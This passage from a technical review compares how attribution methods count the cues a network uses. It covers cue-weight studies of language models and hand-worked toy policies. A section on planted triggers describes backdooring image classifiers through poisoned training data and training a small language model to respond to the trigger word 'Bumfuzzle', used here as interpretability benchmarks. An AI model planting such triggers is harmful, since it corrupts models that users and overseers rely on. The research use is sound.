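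The index also does not show whether the other cues together can outweigh the strongest one. The weights 21, 10, 5 and 4 have the same Gini index as the weights 18, 14, 6 and 2, which is 0.35, but the first set is noncompensatory and the second is compensatory, since its last three weights add up to 22. Four noncompensatory weights always have an index above 0.31, so the averages of 0.07 and 0.18 are too low for a typical network in those conditions to have such weights. In the first condition, only conflict trials could show whether the strongest cue can be outweighed.

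Negative weights can also distort the index, because the paper's formula divides by the sum of the weights, which can then be close to zero. The formula gives sensible values only if the weights are all positive or are replaced by their absolute values.

Jagadish and colleagues also compared rules on the choices of people who knew neither the order nor the directions of the cues. The candidates were ERMI, a one-cue rule, an equal-weight rule, an ordinary neural network and a network meta-learned on artificial tasks. They estimated that ERMI best explained the choices of 73% of people when the options had two cues and 63% when they had four. Both simple rules therefore did worse than a learner that weights several cues, as the 2022 study predicts for this condition.

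#### A simple policy inside a larger one

The number of cues that a network's behaviour depends on can differ from the number that one part of it uses. Moskovitz and colleagues built an agent from two recurrent networks that receive the same inputs, the second of which determines the action. Training penalises the complexity of the first network and any departure of the second from the first.

On the choice task from 2022, the agent relied on one cue when the penalty for departing was strong. With a weaker penalty, its choices combined several cues, though the first network by itself still favoured one. In that case, an experiment that measured only the agent's choices would reveal only the compensatory rule, in which several cues are combined.

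The same thing happened when the agent had to navigate a grid. A signal showed which of two goals to head for, and one goal came up more often than the other. The complete agent went to whichever goal the signal indicated. After the researchers disabled the second network, the agent always went to the more frequent goal. Changing the signal and watching the route directly tests whether the policy uses this cue, and the test showed that the complete agent did but its simpler part did not.

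### Cue weights of language models

Fitted weights can describe language models whose internal workings are inaccessible. Three studies from 2026 do this using court and credit cases, hotel reviews, and products, in order of increasing control over the cues.

#### Court and credit decisions

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared the weights that language models give to cues with the weights given by organisations they might work for. Ten models judged 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which the researchers had reduced to 45 yes-or-no cues, such as features of the delay or of access to a lawyer. Five of the models also judged 1,000 German credit applications with 20 cues. For each model and organisation, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights.

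They measured agreement by the cosine similarity between two lists of weights, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. On the court cases, the similarity ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. On the credit cases, no model scored above 0.06 without further instructions.

The fitted rules predicted the models' credit decisions well. The measure of fit is the AUC, the probability that the rule scores a randomly chosen approved case higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. On held-out cases, it was between 0.91 and 0.94 for the five models, compared with 0.78 for the bank. A weighted sum is therefore a good summary of how the models ordered the applicants. However, the study did not fit a one-cue or equal-weight rule to the same decisions, so the weighted sum may not be the right rule.

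The weights are also less reliable than the fit. The cases are historical records, so their cues are correlated, and a ridge penalty divides weight between correlated cues. If income and rent always move together and a model uses only income, the regression gives each half the weight, so the model appears to use two cues. DeepSeek-v3.2 also approved only 33 of the 600 applications in the main comparison (5.5%), which is very few for estimating the weights of 20 cues.

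The weights changed when the prompt included a description of the bank's policy. On average, the share of the weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, on the length of the loan from 0.06 to 0.18, and on its size from 0.08 to 0.16. The share on foreign worker status fell in four of the five models, although the bank's decisions depended on that status. A count of the cues a language model uses therefore applies to a particular prompt.

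Asking the models how important each cue was could not replace fitting a decision rule to their choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but judging by the fitted weights, the models used this cue less than the bank did.

#### Genuine and fake hotel reviews

Laubrock asked open language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The lens analysis used 15 cues, including review length, emotional words, spatial details and first-person pronouns. Together, the cues predicted moderately well whether a review was genuine (Rₑ = 0.56). The models often weighted the cues badly, with matching indices ranging from 0.15 to 0.83. Post-training lowered the index from 0.83 to 0.26 in one model and raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in another.

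After this further training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail had almost no relation to whether a review was genuine (a correlation of 0.03). They ignored first-person pronouns, which were the best single cue (−0.33). Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity still separated genuine from fake reviews well, which shows that a network can represent a cue without using it in its answer.

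Before the further training, the models judged favourable reviews to be more truthful than unfavourable ones. Whether a review was favourable was not one of the 15 listed cues, but it accounted for 41% to 90% of the variance in the models' judgements. The lens analysis could not detect this influence because Laubrock had centred each of the 15 cues separately within the favourable and the unfavourable reviews. A researcher who looked only at the 15 weights would have concluded that the models relied on many weak cues, and would have missed the most important one.

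Laubrock stresses that the analysis is correlational and that many of the text properties are correlated with one another. The analysis shows which properties the answers correlate with, but not which ones cause them. Changing only the number of first-person pronouns in a review, for example, would directly test whether that property affects the answers.

#### Price, quality and context

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 language models about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a premium one that was better but more expensive, so the quality and price cues always conflicted. In one set of questions, they kept the descriptions fixed and multiplied the premium price by one of ten factors between one and two. In another, they kept the prices fixed and varied the premium product's description. A separate language model scored the quality of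 each description from 0 to 100.

They estimated the weights for the ten models that provided probabilities for their answers. All ten responded to both cues in the expected direction. On average, doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price made the premium choice 15 percentage points less likely, and doubling the same ratio for quality scores made it 44 points more likely. Quality isn't necessarily the stronger cue, because doubling the score and doubling the price are changes on unrelated scales.

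The questions also varied a third cue, a sentence about the situation. Some sentences suggested pleasure, such as buying a treat after a small success, and others suggested a practical purpose, such as replacing something that had run out. All 12 models chose the premium product more often after a sentence about pleasure than after a practical one, and on average more than twice as often. If the situation had been the same in every question, only the other two cues could have been detected.

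Sun and colleagues expected the sentences to work by changing the weights, as a theory of human choice predicts, so that pleasure would make price count for less and quality for more. Only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence type showed both changes, and 12% showed the opposite of both. The sentences affected the choices consistently without changing the two weights in a consistent way. For most models, the sentence is therefore better described as an additional cue in the weighted sum than as a single change in how the model trades price against quality.

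The average responses don't show how each model combines price and quality. A model might trade them off gradually, or it might choose the better product unless the price passes some limit. If that limit varies between products, the average rate of choosing the better product falls smoothly as its price rises in both cases. Each product's choices across all ten prices and several levels of quality would distinguish the two. Better quality would raise the price at which the model switches to the standard product under a gradual trade-off, but not under a fixed limit.

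## Checking the counts on policies whose cues are known

Nobody knows how many cues most trained networks use, so a surprising count could come from the network or from the method. Testing the method on policies simple enough to work out by hand removes this doubt. Two such policies each have ten yes-or-no cues, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. The decision to explain is a yes on an input where all ten cues are present.

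- Policy A returns yes when at least five cues are present.
- Policy B gives the cues weights of 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1, and returns yes when the weights of the cues present add up to at least 512.

Policy A treats all cues alike. In Policy B, the nine smaller weights add up to 511, so the total reaches 512 exactly when the first cue is present. The other cues therefore cannot change the decision.

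| Method | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of the score, squared shares | 10 | 3.0 |
| Attribution of the score, entropy | 10 | 4.0 |
| Shapley values of the decision | 10 | 1 |
| Smallest sufficient subset, masking with 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Smallest sufficient subset, masking with ½ | 0 | 1 (any of the ten) |
| Anchor with 95% precision, fair-coin cues | 4 | 1 |
| Guarantee for every value | 5 | 1 |
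| Necessary cues | 0 | 1 |
| Removals (setting to 0) that change the decision | 6 | 1 |
| Cues that can change the decision on some input | 10 | 1 |

### Where the differences come from

#### The score and the decision

Policy A's score is the number of cues present. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each cue an attribution of 1, and ten equal shares give an effective number of 10. In Policy B, each cue's attribution is its weight. The weights add up to 1,023 and their squares to 349,525, so the effective number based on squared shares is 1,023² / 349,525, or 3.0. The entropy of the shares is 1.38, which gives an effective number of e^1.38, or 4.0.

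Both numbers for Policy B describe its score correctly, since removing the second cue lowers the total by 256, but they are poor measures of how many cues its decision depends on. A network that keeps the first weight at 512 and divides the remaining 511 equally among the other nine cues makes the same decision on every input, yet its effective number is 3.6 by squared shares and 6.0 by entropy. A third network that gives those nine cues zero weight also makes the same decisions, and its effective number is 1.

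Computing Shapley values for the decision itself removes this error. In Policy B, adding the first cue changes the output from no to yes in every order, so that cue gets all the credit. In Policy A, whichever cue is added fifth changes the output. Each of the ten cues is fifth in a tenth of the orders, so each gets 0.1 and the count remains 10. This count is the number of cues that share the credit, which is twice the five needed for a yes.

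#### Likely and certain

When k of Policy A's cues are fixed as present and each of the others is present with probability ½, the chance of a yes is as follows.

| Cues fixed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.623 | 0.746 | 0.855 | 0.938 | 0.984 | 1 |

With four cues fixed, the answer is no only if the other six are all absent, which has a probability of 1/64. With three fixed, the answer is no if at most one of the other seven is present, which has a probability of 8/128. An anchor with a 95% target therefore needs four cues, while a guarantee needs five.

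The fair coin matches the sampling that Lopardo and colleagues found in the standard software for text, but the counts change with the probability that each cue is present. If that probability is 80%, Policy A returns yes with probability 0.994 before any cue is fixed. If it is 30%, fixing four cues raises the probability of yes to only 0.882, so the anchor needs a fifth. Policy B's anchor has one cue at any of these probabilities, because fixing the first cue makes the answer certain. With fair coins, fixing the other nine cues instead leaves the precision at ½.

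#### Values that cannot occur

Masking with ½ gives the most misleading results in the table. ½ is the average value of a fair yes-or-no cue, but no real input contains it. In Policy A, ten cues masked with ½ add up to 5, which is enough for a yes, so the search for a sufficient subset returns the empty set.

Carter and colleagues justify masking with averages partly because, for a linear model, it should change the output by the same amount as drawing values from the data. This holds for Policy A's score, which averages 5 with either method, but not for its decision, which is yes 62% of the time with random draws and always yes with averages.

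In Policy B, setting all ten cues to ½ gives a total of 511.5, just below the threshold. Restoring the last cue to 1 adds 0.5, which brings the total to exactly 512. Restoring any other cue adds more, so each of the ten looks sufficient alone, and the full search returns ten subsets of one cue. The size of the smallest subset is correct, but nine of the ten subsets contain a cue that the policy ignores. The first cue also looks unnecessary, because setting it to ½ leaves a total of 767. If a deletion curve replaces removed cues with ½, the decision doesn't change to no until the tenth removal.

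A tiny change to the threshold reverses the result. If Policy B required 511.2 instead of 512, it would make the same decision on all 1,024 real inputs, but setting all ten cues to one half would be enough for a yes, so the count would be zero. The count changes because the method measures how the formula behaves between the inputs that can occur.

#### Sufficient and necessary

Any five cues are enough for a yes in Policy A, but no single cue is necessary, because nine remain after any one is removed. Setting cues to zero one at a time changes the decision at the sixth removal, when only four are left. The counts of 5, 0 and 6 are all correct, and they differ because the input contains more evidence than the decision needs.

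When an input has exactly five cues present, there is no surplus. Attribution with a zero baseline, masking with zeros and counting necessary cues all give 5, and the first removal changes the decision. The policy is the same in both cases, so a gap between the sufficient and necessary counts can come from the input as well as from the rule. As with the address function, the count for one decision does not give the count for the whole policy, which is 10 for Policy A whatever the input.

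### Networks with a known formula

Researchers can run the same kind of check with real software by building small networks whose weights carry out a chosen formula. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of a collection of such networks by hand, most with ten inputs, and also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. They compared each method's scores with the scores the formula implies.

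All the methods did well on a weighted sum but differed on other formulas. One set of networks returns true when all ten inputs are true (AND), and another when at least one is (OR). Integrated gradients matched the expected scores exactly on both hand-built networks, while KernelSHAP had a mean squared error of about 0.35. On trained networks, the error of integrated gradients rose to 0.044 for AND and 0.034 for OR, although these networks had learned the tasks almost perfectly. Part of that error may come from the reference scores, because a trained network may not compute its answer the way the formula does.

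A perfect result on this test would not validate a count. When all ten inputs are true, the expected score for each input is 0.2 under both AND, where every input is necessary, and OR, where any one is sufficient. Shapley values are also the same in these two cases.

The hand-built networks also revealed an error in the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used software library. In one network, some inputs add the same constant to every class score, so they cannot affect the prediction, but Captum gave them large attribution scores, with a mean square of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that the library applied a normalisation step to the wrong output, and correcting this reduced the mean square to zero. An investigator using the uncorrected version would have counted cues that have no influence on the prediction.

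### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a response that someone plants in a network, through its training data, to a particular pattern called a trigger. Backdoors give researchers networks of realistic size that are known to use a particular cue. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, blended a fixed pattern into 10% of the training images and relabelled those images as a single target class.

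| Images | Accuracy on clean images, without and with the backdoor | Triggered images given the target label, without and with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3%, 92.8% | 0.8%, 100% |
| GTSRB | 97.3%, 97.0% | 0.1%, 100% |
| ImageNet | 72.4%, 71.7% | 0.0%, 99.8% |

The test then has three steps:

1. Add the trigger to a test image and compute attribution scores for the target label.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the clean image.
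3. Record how often the network still returns the target label, and what share of the trigger the selected pixels covered.

The replacement pixels come from the original photograph, so the test avoids grey patches and other obviously artificial values. A partly restored image can still be unfamiliar, and Yang and colleagues concede that their method does not fully solve this problem.

They compared nine attribution methods. Two of them, GradCAM and FullGrad, build a coarse map from the network's internal layers. Three use the gradient at the input (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided GradCAM), and four are integrated gradients and variants with other baselines. The coarse maps generally did worst. Gradient-based methods did best on CIFAR-10, while integration methods did best on GTSRB and were more consistent across datasets. SmoothGrad and AGI, a variant of integrated gradients, were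 the best at locating the trigger. Making the trigger more visible did not make it easier to find.

The results also depended on settings that papers often leave out. Gradient-based methods did better when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, and the coarse maps did better when the researchers computed them for the probability of the label instead of the raw class score.

This benchmark tests whether a method finds the right pixels, which is not quite the same as counting them. The whole planted pattern changes the label, but the network may need only part of it. If any half of the trigger is enough, the network treats the trigger's pixels much as Policy A treats its cues. A ranking that put only one half first would find a sufficient subset but score low on coverage because it missed the other half. The share of images that keep the target label is more useful for counting, because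 it shows how many pixels an investigator has to restore to undo the backdoor.

#### A trigger word in a language model

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the trigger word "Bumfuzzle". A milder version of the training left the model's accuracy on school mathematics at about 50%, while a stronger version reduced it to 8%. Both resulting models answered with that character every time the trigger appeared. The table shows roughly how much of the positive attribution fell on the trigger.

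| Method | Milder training | Stronger training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

On the second model, removing tokens one at a time gives the right count of one word, while integrated gradients would make the answer appear to depend on much of the prompt. Lee and colleagues point out that integrated gradients passes through nonexistent inputs halfway between two words. This is the same problem as with the halves in Policies A and B.

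The first model is harder to interpret. Its answer was just as reliable, but the trigger received less than a tenth of the attribution even when words were removed directly. Given how this method defines attribution, removing other words must have lowered the numerical output. A likely explanation is that these removals lowered the score without changing the decision, though the study does not test this.

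#### The need for a control network

A method can highlight a planted cue for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained one group of networks with the watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, a second with it on half of each, and a third without it.

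The first group did use the watermark, since its AUC fell from 0.92 on images with the same pattern of watermarks to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Attribution scores hardly reflected this difference. In all three groups, five common methods, including integrated gradients, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance per pixel. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the network had learned the watermark as a clue or as an irrelevant pattern explained only 2% or 3%.

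Some of the importance that attribution assigns to the watermark may be justified. Clark and colleagues note that a network trained with the watermark equally often on both animals may use it to infer the picture underneath. The networks trained without the watermark also performed slightly worse on watermarked images, so the unfamiliar pattern influenced their output. The study shows that attribution does not reveal whether a cue was informative in training, but it does not show that the scores are unrelated to the network's function.

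In a second experiment, the researchers reversed the numerical code for brightness, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, and trained the networks again. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance than before the watermark was added. Any count based on those scores would depend on an arbitrary choice of how to encode brightness.

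A planted-cue test needs a comparison network that did not learn the cue. If a method finds the cue equally well in both networks, its success is weak evidence of what either one uses.

### Known data and unknown networks

In many benchmarks, researchers know which inputs determined the labels, but not which inputs the trained network uses. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) used generated data with 20 inputs and three classes. In two of its three tasks, only five inputs affected the label and the other 15 were noise. The table shows the share of attribution that fell on the noise inputs. The effective number of cues listed after each share is calculated as if attribution were divided equally among the five real inputs and equally among the 15 noise inputs.

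| Method | Linear task: noise share (effective number) | Nonlinear task: noise share (effective number) |
|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.066 (5.7) | 0.244 (8.5) |
| SHAP | 0.160 (7.0) | 0.409 (12.3) |
| LIME | 0.172 (7.2) | 0.619 (18.3) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 (8.5) | 0.453 (13.6) |
| Gradient times input | 0.299 (9.6) | 0.461 (13.8) |

Most of these methods give counts above ten on the nonlinear task, which has only five real inputs. The attribution on the noise inputs might be correct, because it is doubtful that the networks used only the real ones. The labels contained random errors, yet Katakam reports that the network reached 100% accuracy on its training data. It must have memorised the errors, and the noise inputs could have helped it do so.

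The same doubt applies to the apparent success of AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method. It multiplies each gradient by a matrix that keeps only the directions in which the output varies most across the training data. This could remove errors in the scores, but it could also hide a noise input that the network used for one decision. Redrawing the noise inputs at random and recording how often the label changes would help show which of these happened.

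The reference scores are also limited for counting because, in the linear task, they measure each input's contribution to the winning class alone. An input that raised all three class scores equally would get credit even though it could not change the label.

#### Measuring the trained network directly

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) change one part of the input, record how the trained network's output changes, and use that change as the reference. Because the reference describes what the network does, it doesn't require assuming that the network learned the rule behind the data, and it remains valid when the network is inaccurate. One of their datasets contains silhouettes of invented birds with up to six parts, such as a beak and a tail. The training images include birds with parts missing,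 so removing a part does not create an unfamiliar input. They tested nine attribution methods this way on images, time series and tables, and found significant limitations.

This reference changes one part at a time, so it cannot detect backups. For Policy A's decision with all ten cues present, it would give every cue a score of zero, so an attribution method that gave each cue a tenth of the credit would look wrong.

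For tables, the change is also very small. The task has three inputs between 0 and 1, and the label is positive when

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The reference score is the effect of lowering one input by 0.01. When all three inputs are 1, the left side is 0.875. Lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces it by only 0.00006, while setting x₁ to zero reduces it to 0.375 and reverses the label. For a network that has learned this formula, the reference score would give almost no importance to an input necessary for the decision. The score measures sensitivity to small changes, so it is a poor standard for methods that measure the effect of removing an input.

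### Limits of planted cues

A planted cue is a known cause of one response, and researchers usually choose one that is easy to learn and distinct from everything else in the input. Natural cues are often weak, correlated and redundant. A method that finds one dominant trigger has passed a test resembling Policy B, but it may still fail on a decision like Policy A's, which depends on many cues. Lee and colleagues likewise warn that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones.

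A network may ignore a planted cue, or use other cues as well. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a way to check whether a text classifier uses the planted cue. The researchers insert a word that determines the label into some of the training texts, then test the network on texts where only that word predicts the label. High accuracy on these texts shows that the network learned to follow the word. Other words may still influence its decisions, so a method that gives them some credit is not necessarily wrong.

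The cues used by a network trained on natural images are usually unknown, so there is nothing to check a count against. Even an outline of the labelled object leaves out any background the network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) therefore places geometric shapes on backgrounds that carry no information about the label, but it still has to assume that the trained network ignores the background.

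Planting a cue can also change the network. Yang and colleagues mention earlier evidence that backdoored networks represent triggered and clean images differently in their hidden layers, and they leave the effect on attribution to later work. Their CIFAR-10 network still classified 92.8% of clean images correctly using cues that nobody planted, so the trigger can't be used to check how many cues those decisions depended on.
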